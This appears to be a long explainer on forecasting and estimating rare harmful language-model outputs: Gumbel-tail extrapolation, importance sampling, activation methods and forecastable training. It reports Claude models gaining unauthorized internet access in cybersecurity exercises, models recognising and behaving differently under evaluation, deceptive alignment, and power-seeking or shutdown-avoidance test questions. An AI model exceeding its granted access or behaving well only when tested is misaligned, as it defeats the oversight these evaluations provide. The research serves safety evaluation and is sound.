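# Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors and Other Ways to Estimate Low-Probability AI Outputs

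## Why ordinary testing misses rare outputs

A language model is a program that takes in a text (the query) and writes another text in reply (the output), usually with some randomness, so the same query can get a different output each time. Before releasing a new model, a developer runs evaluations, which are tests that give the model a set of queries and check its outputs for unwanted content, such as working instructions for making a poison gas. Evaluations are good at catching frequent failures, but some outputs are so improbable that a test of practical size will most likely contain none, even though the released model will produce some because it answers far more queries. A small field within AI safety tries to estimate, before release, how probable those outputs are.

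Ordinary testing misses rare outputs mostly because it uses too few queries, and researchers have tried to make up for this in several ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to much larger numbers of queries. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, works on estimating very small probabilities from reweighted samples and from a model's internal activations. Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, usually without estimating probabilities.

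### The gap in scale

Jones and colleagues say a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, an article on a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. That is roughly 29,000 a second, so ChatGPT received more messages each second than a typical evaluation set contains. The daily figure is probably higher now. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its products had passed one billion active users, and OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

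Most of those messages carry no particular risk. But if only one in 100,000 were a dangerous request, the model would still receive 25,000 of them a day, more than a typical safety evaluation contains. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after a million real ones.

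### Two sources of chance

A failure appears only when a risky query arrives and the model then samples a bad output for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety evaluations explore only the queries and sample just one or a few outputs for each.

The randomness in a model's output comes from sampling each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula divides the logits by a number called the sampling temperature and turns the results into probabilities. At temperature 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the top-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the model always picks the top one.

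Testing one output per request can miss harmful answers that appear when a model is sampled many times, as an experiment by Angell and colleagues shows. They gave five small open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. With one greedy output per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Phi-4 went from 1.0% to 27.1%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B in the greedy test but scored ten points lower with 10,000 samples. An automated judge scored the answers, and wrongly flagging one harmless answer in several thousand would inflate these percentages, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

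Some vocabulary makes the distinction precise. The *target behavior* is the output property whose probability one wants, such as giving harmful instructions, and a yes-or-no test B decides it: B(o) = 1 if the output o has the property, and 0 if not. The *query distribution* is the probability distribution from which, by assumption, the inputs to the model come. The *elicitation probability* of a query x is the probability that x, answered once with random sampling, produces the target behavior. In symbols:

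p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], where o is a random output of the model for x.

The direct way to measure p(x), the probability that query x produces the target behavior, is to sample many outputs for x and count how many show the behavior. If 3 outputs in 10,000 contain working instructions for making chlorine gas, the estimate of p(x) is 0.0003. Averaging p(x) over the query distribution gives the overall failure rate p, the chance that one random query, answered once, produces the behavior.

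Two models can have the same average failure rate even if their failures are spread differently across queries. For example, every query to model A might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, while one query in a million to model B always fails and the rest never do. Both have an overall failure rate of one in a million, and an evaluation with one output per query cannot distinguish them. But anyone who finds a failing query for model B can reproduce the failure at will and share the query, while model A has no such query. Real models lie somewhere in between, so researchers describe the spread of elicitation probabilities by its quantiles. The 99% quantile, for instance, is the value that 99% of queries fall below. The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities form the *tail*.

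### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws m queries independently from the query distribution, samples one output for each, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. If the failure rate were above 3/m, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one failure. The table applies the rule to four test sizes and shows how many failures remain compatible with a test that finds none.

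| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million queries | Failures still possible in 2.5 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 75,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 2,500 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 2.5 |

Three billion tests is more than a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every output. The rule also assumes independent draws, so a thousand paraphrases of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to a thousand.

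These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a rate that is very low by the standards of a test can still produce failures in use. Jones and colleagues define the *aggregate risk* as the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the target behavior:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries. For a million queries at one in a million each, this comes to 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 1 − 1/e, which is 63%. The same model would pass a thousand-query evaluation 99.9% of the time. (Angell and colleagues use the same numbers in a footnote and approximate the probability as 1. That is really the expected number of failures. The probability is lower because some batches of a million contain two or more failures and 37% contain none.)

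OpenAI's large-scale direct testing has run into the same limit. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write its own. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, but does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In OpenAI's example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

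### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Developers' reports sometimes describe a misbehavior as rare without giving a number. For example, the overview of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions "active obfuscation in rare cases" by earlier versions. Later in 2026, Anthropic published an assessment with both a count and a denominator. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To find other cases, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including ones from its red team, other evaluations and training environments. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same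 four incidents and no others as severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. If the transcripts were independent draws and the scan missed nothing, the 95% upper bound would be about one in 53 million, because with four failures the numerator in the rule rises from 3 to about 9.2. That bound covers only incidents this severe, of a type the scan could detect, in that particular mixture of transcripts. It does not apply to customer traffic, which Anthropic's testing and training data do not represent. The scan may also have missed incidents, since an earlier, narrower search overlooked the fourth one.

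The rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. That earlier search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts, a rate about 2,500 times higher than one in 120 million. Anthropic then built a replica of the situation, in which Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The replica was a simulation, so these percentages may not match the real situation exactly. Still, the rate of one in 120 million seems to be low mainly because models rarely encountered the situation, and very little because they showed restraint once in it.

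### Four kinds of claim

People make four kinds of claim about rare failures, and each needs different support. A statistical bound, such as 3/m, holds at a stated confidence for a stated query distribution. It requires no theory of how the model works, but a tighter bound requires more tests. An estimate is a best guess at the probability, such as the rates OpenAI calculates from its simulated deployments. Even a method that is right on average can give a badly wrong estimate in a particular case, especially when the estimate depends on a handful of rare hits.

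A forecast estimates probabilities beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues measure the highest elicitation probabilities in a test and assume that the tail keeps the same mathematical shape further out, where they have no queries to check it against. If that assumption holds, a few tests can support forecasts far beyond the data. A found example is a specific query with a specific bad output, which is what red-teaming looks for. It proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. Anthropic's four incidents are primarily found examples, and they would be just as serious if the total number of cases were unknown.

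Bounds, estimates and forecasts all assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and note that data from a beta test would only partly help, because usage changes over time. A difference between the two distributions is called a *distribution shift*. Suppose one type of query has an elicitation probability of 10%, and makes up one in a million queries in testing but one in a thousand in deployment. These queries would then cause one failure per ten thousand queries in deployment, compared with one per ten million in testing, even though the model is the same. The bound from the tests would still be valid for the test distribution, but may not hold in deployment. Forecasts are even more sensitive to distribution shift because they depend on a few extreme queries, which can change completely even when the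 average query barely changes. Even a small change can matter, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query can shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared their predictions for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. Their worst prediction was for how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, but the comparison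 covered only ordinary ChatGPT traffic, without business customers or file attachments, and only behaviors common enough to count, so we can't infer from it how much the rates of rarer behaviors change.

Test queries can also differ from real ones by looking like tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its elicitation probabilities are lowest on the queries that testers use. New uses also bring new inputs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its evaluations had not captured, and paused access. Anthropic likewise observed the most concerning early behaviors of Claude Mythos Preview in complex internal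 use, not in its evaluation suite.

A query that produced a rare output in testing is still a valid example if the distribution of queries changes. But estimating how often anyone will send that query, or one like it, to the deployed model requires knowing the query distribution there.

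## Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

When test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, they differ mainly in number. Jones and colleagues, from Anthropic, Mila and UC Berkeley, published a forecasting method for this case in February 2025. It relies on differences in risk between queries that get safe answers in a test. One query's elicitation probability may be 1 in 1,000 while another's is 1 in a billion. The highest elicitation probability is usually higher among 1,000 test queries than among 100, and the method extrapolates this increase to the number of queries in deployment.

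### What the method forecasts

The central quantity is Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Q(100) is the 99% quantile, and Q(100,000) is the 99.999% quantile. A test of 1,000 queries can measure Q(100) well and Q(1,000) roughly, but Q(100,000) is out of its reach, so the method has to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues turn the extrapolated values into three measures of risk:

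- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. The forecast is simply Q(n).
- *Behavior frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. If Q(n) reaches the threshold at n = 1 million, the forecast frequency is one in a million.
- *Aggregate risk* is, as before, the chance of at least one failure in n queries. The forecast comes from a simulation that draws n elicitation probabilities, using the test data for ordinary queries and the extrapolated values for the riskiest ones.

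Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find an effective prompt and reuse it, but aggregate risk matters more when a single failure would be catastrophic.

### From ten scores to a straight line

The *Gumbel-tail method* takes m test queries and proceeds as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.
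3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each its survival probability S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

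A straight line in these units means that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% quantile is p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1% quantile is p = 0.0001. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it will fall by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of queries n | −log p | Q(n) |
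|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

The line through the two measured points has a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5. (Equation 5 in the paper has a sign slip, with log n − b in place of log n + b. Used literally, it would put the forecast for 100,000 queries at 99.6% instead of 1.7%.)

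The same line gives the other two measures. It reaches a threshold of 50% at about 2.4 billion queries, so the forecast behavior frequency is one in 2.4 billion. The aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 12%, assuming the lower 99% of queries are much safer than the rest. This is seven times the worst-query risk, because many queries with moderately high elicitation probabilities add up.

The forecast in this example is also sensitive to noise in the test. If the top 0.1% quantile were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%. If it were 0.0003, the forecast would rise to 6%.

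### Why the tail might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Its central theorem concerns the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three forms, and one of them is the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the survival probability is

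S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β) for large ψ,

so log S ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β, which is a straight line with slope a = −1/β.

Jones and colleagues offer a looser argument for why the scores should lead to a Gumbel distribution rather than one of the other two, based on an analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining. A language model's loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, and the logarithm of that loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so −log p for the riskiest query might fall in the same way as n grows. This is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line fits.

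Even a Gumbel limit would not guarantee that the logarithm of the survival probability follows a straight line over a long range of scores. Maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal distribution's survival probability curves steadily downward. A line fitted to one part of that curve would overestimate scores further out.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides some independent evidence on the shape of such tails. Zhou scored the toxicity of four models' answers to 30,000 prompts each. On a log-odds scale, the estimated shape parameter, which is zero for a Gumbel-type tail, ranged from −0.18 to 0.00. Two of the four confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, which suggests tails somewhat shorter than Gumbel. These were scores of single answers on a different scale, so they provide little direct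 evidence about elicitation probabilities. Zhou's warning about small samples is more relevant. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change the shape parameter by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot data had passed a goodness-of-fit test in every condition. The Gumbel-tail method reduces noise by assuming the shape instead of estimating it, but ten points that appear to lie on a straight line are weak evidence for that assumption.

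### Tests on dangerous substances and misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues first tried to forecast misuse. They chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine topics involving dangerous biological agents. For each of the 19, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit harmful information. The researchers then drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual highest risk among them. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

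Measuring so many elicitation probabilities by sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so in most of these tests Jones and colleagues instead computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. For behavior frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. A model could give the same information in many other wordings, so most of the evidence for the method concerns the probability of a fixed text, not of harm in general. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut and propose ways to estimate the real elicitation probability with less compute.

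The paper compares its forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and calculates the expected maximum from it. Normal scores also belong to the Gumbel family, so the comparison mainly tests whether it is better to forecast from the ten riskiest queries or the whole test set. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

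| Test | Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances | Worst-query risk | 1.67 (47×) | 2.37 (235×) |
| Dangerous substances | Behavior frequency | 0.80 (6×) | 3.66 (4,500×) |
| Dangerous substances | Aggregate risk | 1.29 (19×) | 2.52 (330×) |
| Misaligned actions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 (1.1×) | 0.12 (1.3×) |
| Misaligned actions | Behavior frequency | 1.05 (11×) | 4.10 (12,500×) |

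The worst-query forecasts for dangerous substances missed by about fiftyfold on average, but their accuracy varied widely. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so the other 28% must have missed by well over a thousandfold on average. Jones and colleagues also report a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, which Anthropic's summary repeats, but it covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Each substance had 100,000 queries, enough for only one such split per substance and model, so the 86% comes from at most 76 forecasts.

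The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries also cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. The average absolute error is 0.172 in the main text and 0.12 in the appendix. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test and above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing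 75% of the time. This hit rate doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. The forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries.

To test forecasts of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. They generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and combined them with 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. Their method's average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These errors are small partly because the probabilities were often high already, and a probability of 70% can't rise by more than 30 percentage points. On questions where no test prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, which are the ones that need a forecast,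 the errors were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the baseline. When they combined each system prompt's answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended use.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed the forecast mathematically and tested it on real user prompts. They show that its error for the highest score in deployment splits into parts:

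forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds + a remainder.

The noise comes from which queries happen to land in the test and in deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from the scale of the tail. With ten points, the noise biases the forecast upward on average, because the method treats the highest test scores as slightly less rare than they usually are and so overestimates how fast scores climb. This fits the result that the method overestimates more often than it underestimates. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as typical and in the favorable direction for safety.

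If the trend is curved, the straight-line forecast will be too high when scores climb more slowly as queries get rarer, and too low when they climb faster.

The last part is the dangerous one because the forecast can be far too low even when the query distribution hasn't changed. Suppose that, in the worked example, one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, and the line would then be fitted only to the other queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten that use the trick, so the worst-query risk would be around 50%, against a forecast of 1.7%. In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which can't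 be detected from readings taken above it.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The target behavior was starting the reply with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

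This result has limited generality because the test used only 44 prompts, fewer than any test by Jones and colleagues, and the factors come from the deployment size that was worst for each model. In a related analysis of one of the models, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. So the method doesn't always underestimate on real prompts, but its tendency to overestimate can't be relied on as a safety margin.

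### Training a model to be forecastable

If common queries carry no information about a rare kind of query, a better method of fitting the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the model's behavior in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

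The main experiment used a password game in which the system prompt contains a secret password and users try to extract it from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. About 0.3% of the prompts contained optimized attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had at least one. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords from 3.08 to 0.07, so forecasts were typically off by less than a factor of 2 instead of more than 50. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a second experiment, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the new method reduced the error 14-fold and ordinary training reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better there only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts.

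A model can also become more predictable by reliably behaving badly. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main safeguard blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score. Adding it to the same early training procedure cut the leak probability by about ten orders of magnitude but made the forecast worse. Only a later procedure, which trained for longer and drew a new random split at every step, improved both.

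On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at training improved the forecasts but ruined the models, which mostly replied with strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. This is a modest gain, because the typical error, measured in powers of ten, is still a little over half its former size. The training also requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, so a developer must already have examples of the rare kinds of failure. The training is most useful for repeated forecasts about familiar kinds of risk.

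### How to read a forecast

If the query distribution stays the same, the tail stays straight, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of query, a developer can use the forecast to estimate the order of magnitude of the worst-query risk, but not as an upper limit. Even if Q(n) were known exactly, the highest of n elicitation probabilities would exceed it 63% of the time, because Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds on average. To be 95% sure of covering the maximum, the developer would have to read the line at about 20 times the planned number of queries. In the worked example, this raises the figure for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 9%. This adjustment allows only for chance variation in the deployment queries, not for errors in the line.

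Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic means extrapolating more than six orders of magnitude, over twice as far as any of their tests. Over that distance, the tail is more likely to depart from the fitted line, and a new kind of query is more likely to appear. They also propose using shorter extrapolations after release, when a developer could keep measuring elicitation probabilities, refit the line as queries come in, and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

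## Estimating probabilities by reweighted sampling and from activations

The Gumbel-tail method relies on a trend continuing beyond the test. *Low probability estimation* means trying to estimate the probability of a rare output directly, using fewer model runs than it would take to see the output once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares two ways of doing this. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the change. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) or to its logits, and calculates the probability from the fit.

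Wu and Hilton ask how often a random input makes one particular token, the target, the model's top choice for the next token. The model decodes greedily, so a given input either always produces the target or never does. They want to estimate the fraction of inputs that do, which is a behavior frequency. Worst-query risk would be of little use here, because it jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as one of the n queries produces the target.

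The inputs come from a formally specified distribution, one that a program can sample from, rather than from real users. This partly reflects Wu and Hilton's interest in *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. To detect such a model, they suggest building a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, because otherwise a harmless model could meet it by accident on some strange input.

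### Reweighting samples

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution, and let B(x) be 1 if x produces the target behavior and 0 if not. The probability of the behavior is the sum of D(x)·B(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by R(x), the probability of x under some other distribution, leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ D(x)·B(x) = Σ R(x)·[D(x)/R(x)]·B(x).

The right-hand side is an average over samples from R in which each hit counts as D(x)/R(x) instead of 1.

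Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and ten of them trigger the behavior, so the true probability is 0.00001. An ordinary sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no hits. Suppose a tester suspects a group of 1,000 inputs and draws half of the samples from that group and half from the rest. Each draw then has a 0.0005 probability of picking a given input in the group, instead of 0.000001, so each hit from the group is weighted by 0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.002. If all ten triggering inputs are in the group, 10,000 samples will contain about 50 hits, and the estimate will be about 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, the true probability.

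This estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability, as long as R gives some probability to every triggering input. A single estimate can still be far off. If the tester guessed wrong and all ten triggering inputs are outside the group, about 95% of runs will find nothing and return zero. Most of the others will return 0.0002, which is twenty times too high.

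An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that failures are very rare, because R may have missed the cases where they occur. The 3/m bound for tests with no failures is also weaker, because it must be multiplied by the largest weight a failure could have. That weight is about 2 in this example, so a clean run of importance sampling rules out less than a clean run of ordinary sampling of the same size.

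### Four estimators

Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers that differ in how they choose R. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each input position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target's logit, then samples the tokens that would raise it more often. It misses the effects of token combinations, such as when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens match.

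Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, with R(x) proportional to D(x)·exp(target logit/T), where T controls how strongly the method favors high logits. R can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk that changes one token at a time, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to R(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the token changes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. MHIS is only approximately unbiased because it estimates the normalizing constant of R from the same walk.

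The two activation methods need no hits at all. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, treats this gap as normally distributed, and calculates how often it would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is more elaborate:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the last activation vector for each, from which the model computes its logits.
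2. Rescale the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Find the shortest vector that would make the target the top token, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along this direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine the *a* of every input with the *b* of every input, and count the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

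With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors. QLD doesn't have to build them all, because for each *b* the winning values of *a* form a single interval, and QLD can use a sorted list to count how many fall inside it.

Step 5 pairs one input's *a* with another's *b*, which is valid only if the two are independent, meaning that *a* carries no information about *b*. The rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square but determines it. QLD will overestimate the probability if high values of *a* tend to occur with remainders that block the target, and underestimate it if they tend to occur with remainders that favor the target.

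QLD also improves on ordinary sampling only if both *a* and *b* affect whether the behavior occurs. In an idealized example with normal distributions, detecting a behavior with probability 10⁻⁸ takes roughly 10,000 samples if *a* and *b* contribute equally, and 28,000 if *b* contributes twice as much as *a*. If only *a* contributes, it takes 100 million, the same as ordinary sampling.

### Results on small transformers

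Wu and Hilton used transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers, and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, random English words and text in capital letters after "He screamed:". They drew every token independently within each distribution. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

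Each estimate's score is its Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant baseline uses the best single estimate for all targets and represents ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
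|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Constant baseline | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which are easier to interpret. For the 4-layer model, they correspond to typical errors of about a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant. MHIS is therefore clearly more informative than the constant, but still imprecise. Results also varied by distribution, and QLD beat MHIS on Spanish text in the 4-layer model.

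ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models are less linear. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its loss fell but leveled off above the importance samplers' loss, which suggests that QLD's main weakness is its independence assumption.

The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula before scoring them. They fitted the formula's three constants using the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown risk would not have.

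### Why ARC still favors activation methods

Importance sampling performed best, but it can work only if it finds inputs that cause the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit string, and finding an input that produces a chosen string is computationally infeasible. An importance sampler would therefore estimate the chosen string's probability as zero. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling might similarly miss a well-hidden trigger for bad behavior in a model.

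Training a model to lower an activation method's estimate might also be a new way to make failures rarer, whereas doing the same with an importance sampler's estimate is essentially adversarial training. ARC acknowledges in its summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS. The researchers didn't implement them because they were more interested in activation methods.

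The experiments also differ greatly from the failures that motivated them. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about a single output token could filter it out. Wu and Hilton note that the definitions allow more realistic behaviors, such as writing code that GPT-4 classifies as buggy, but they didn't test any.

### A former colleague's objections

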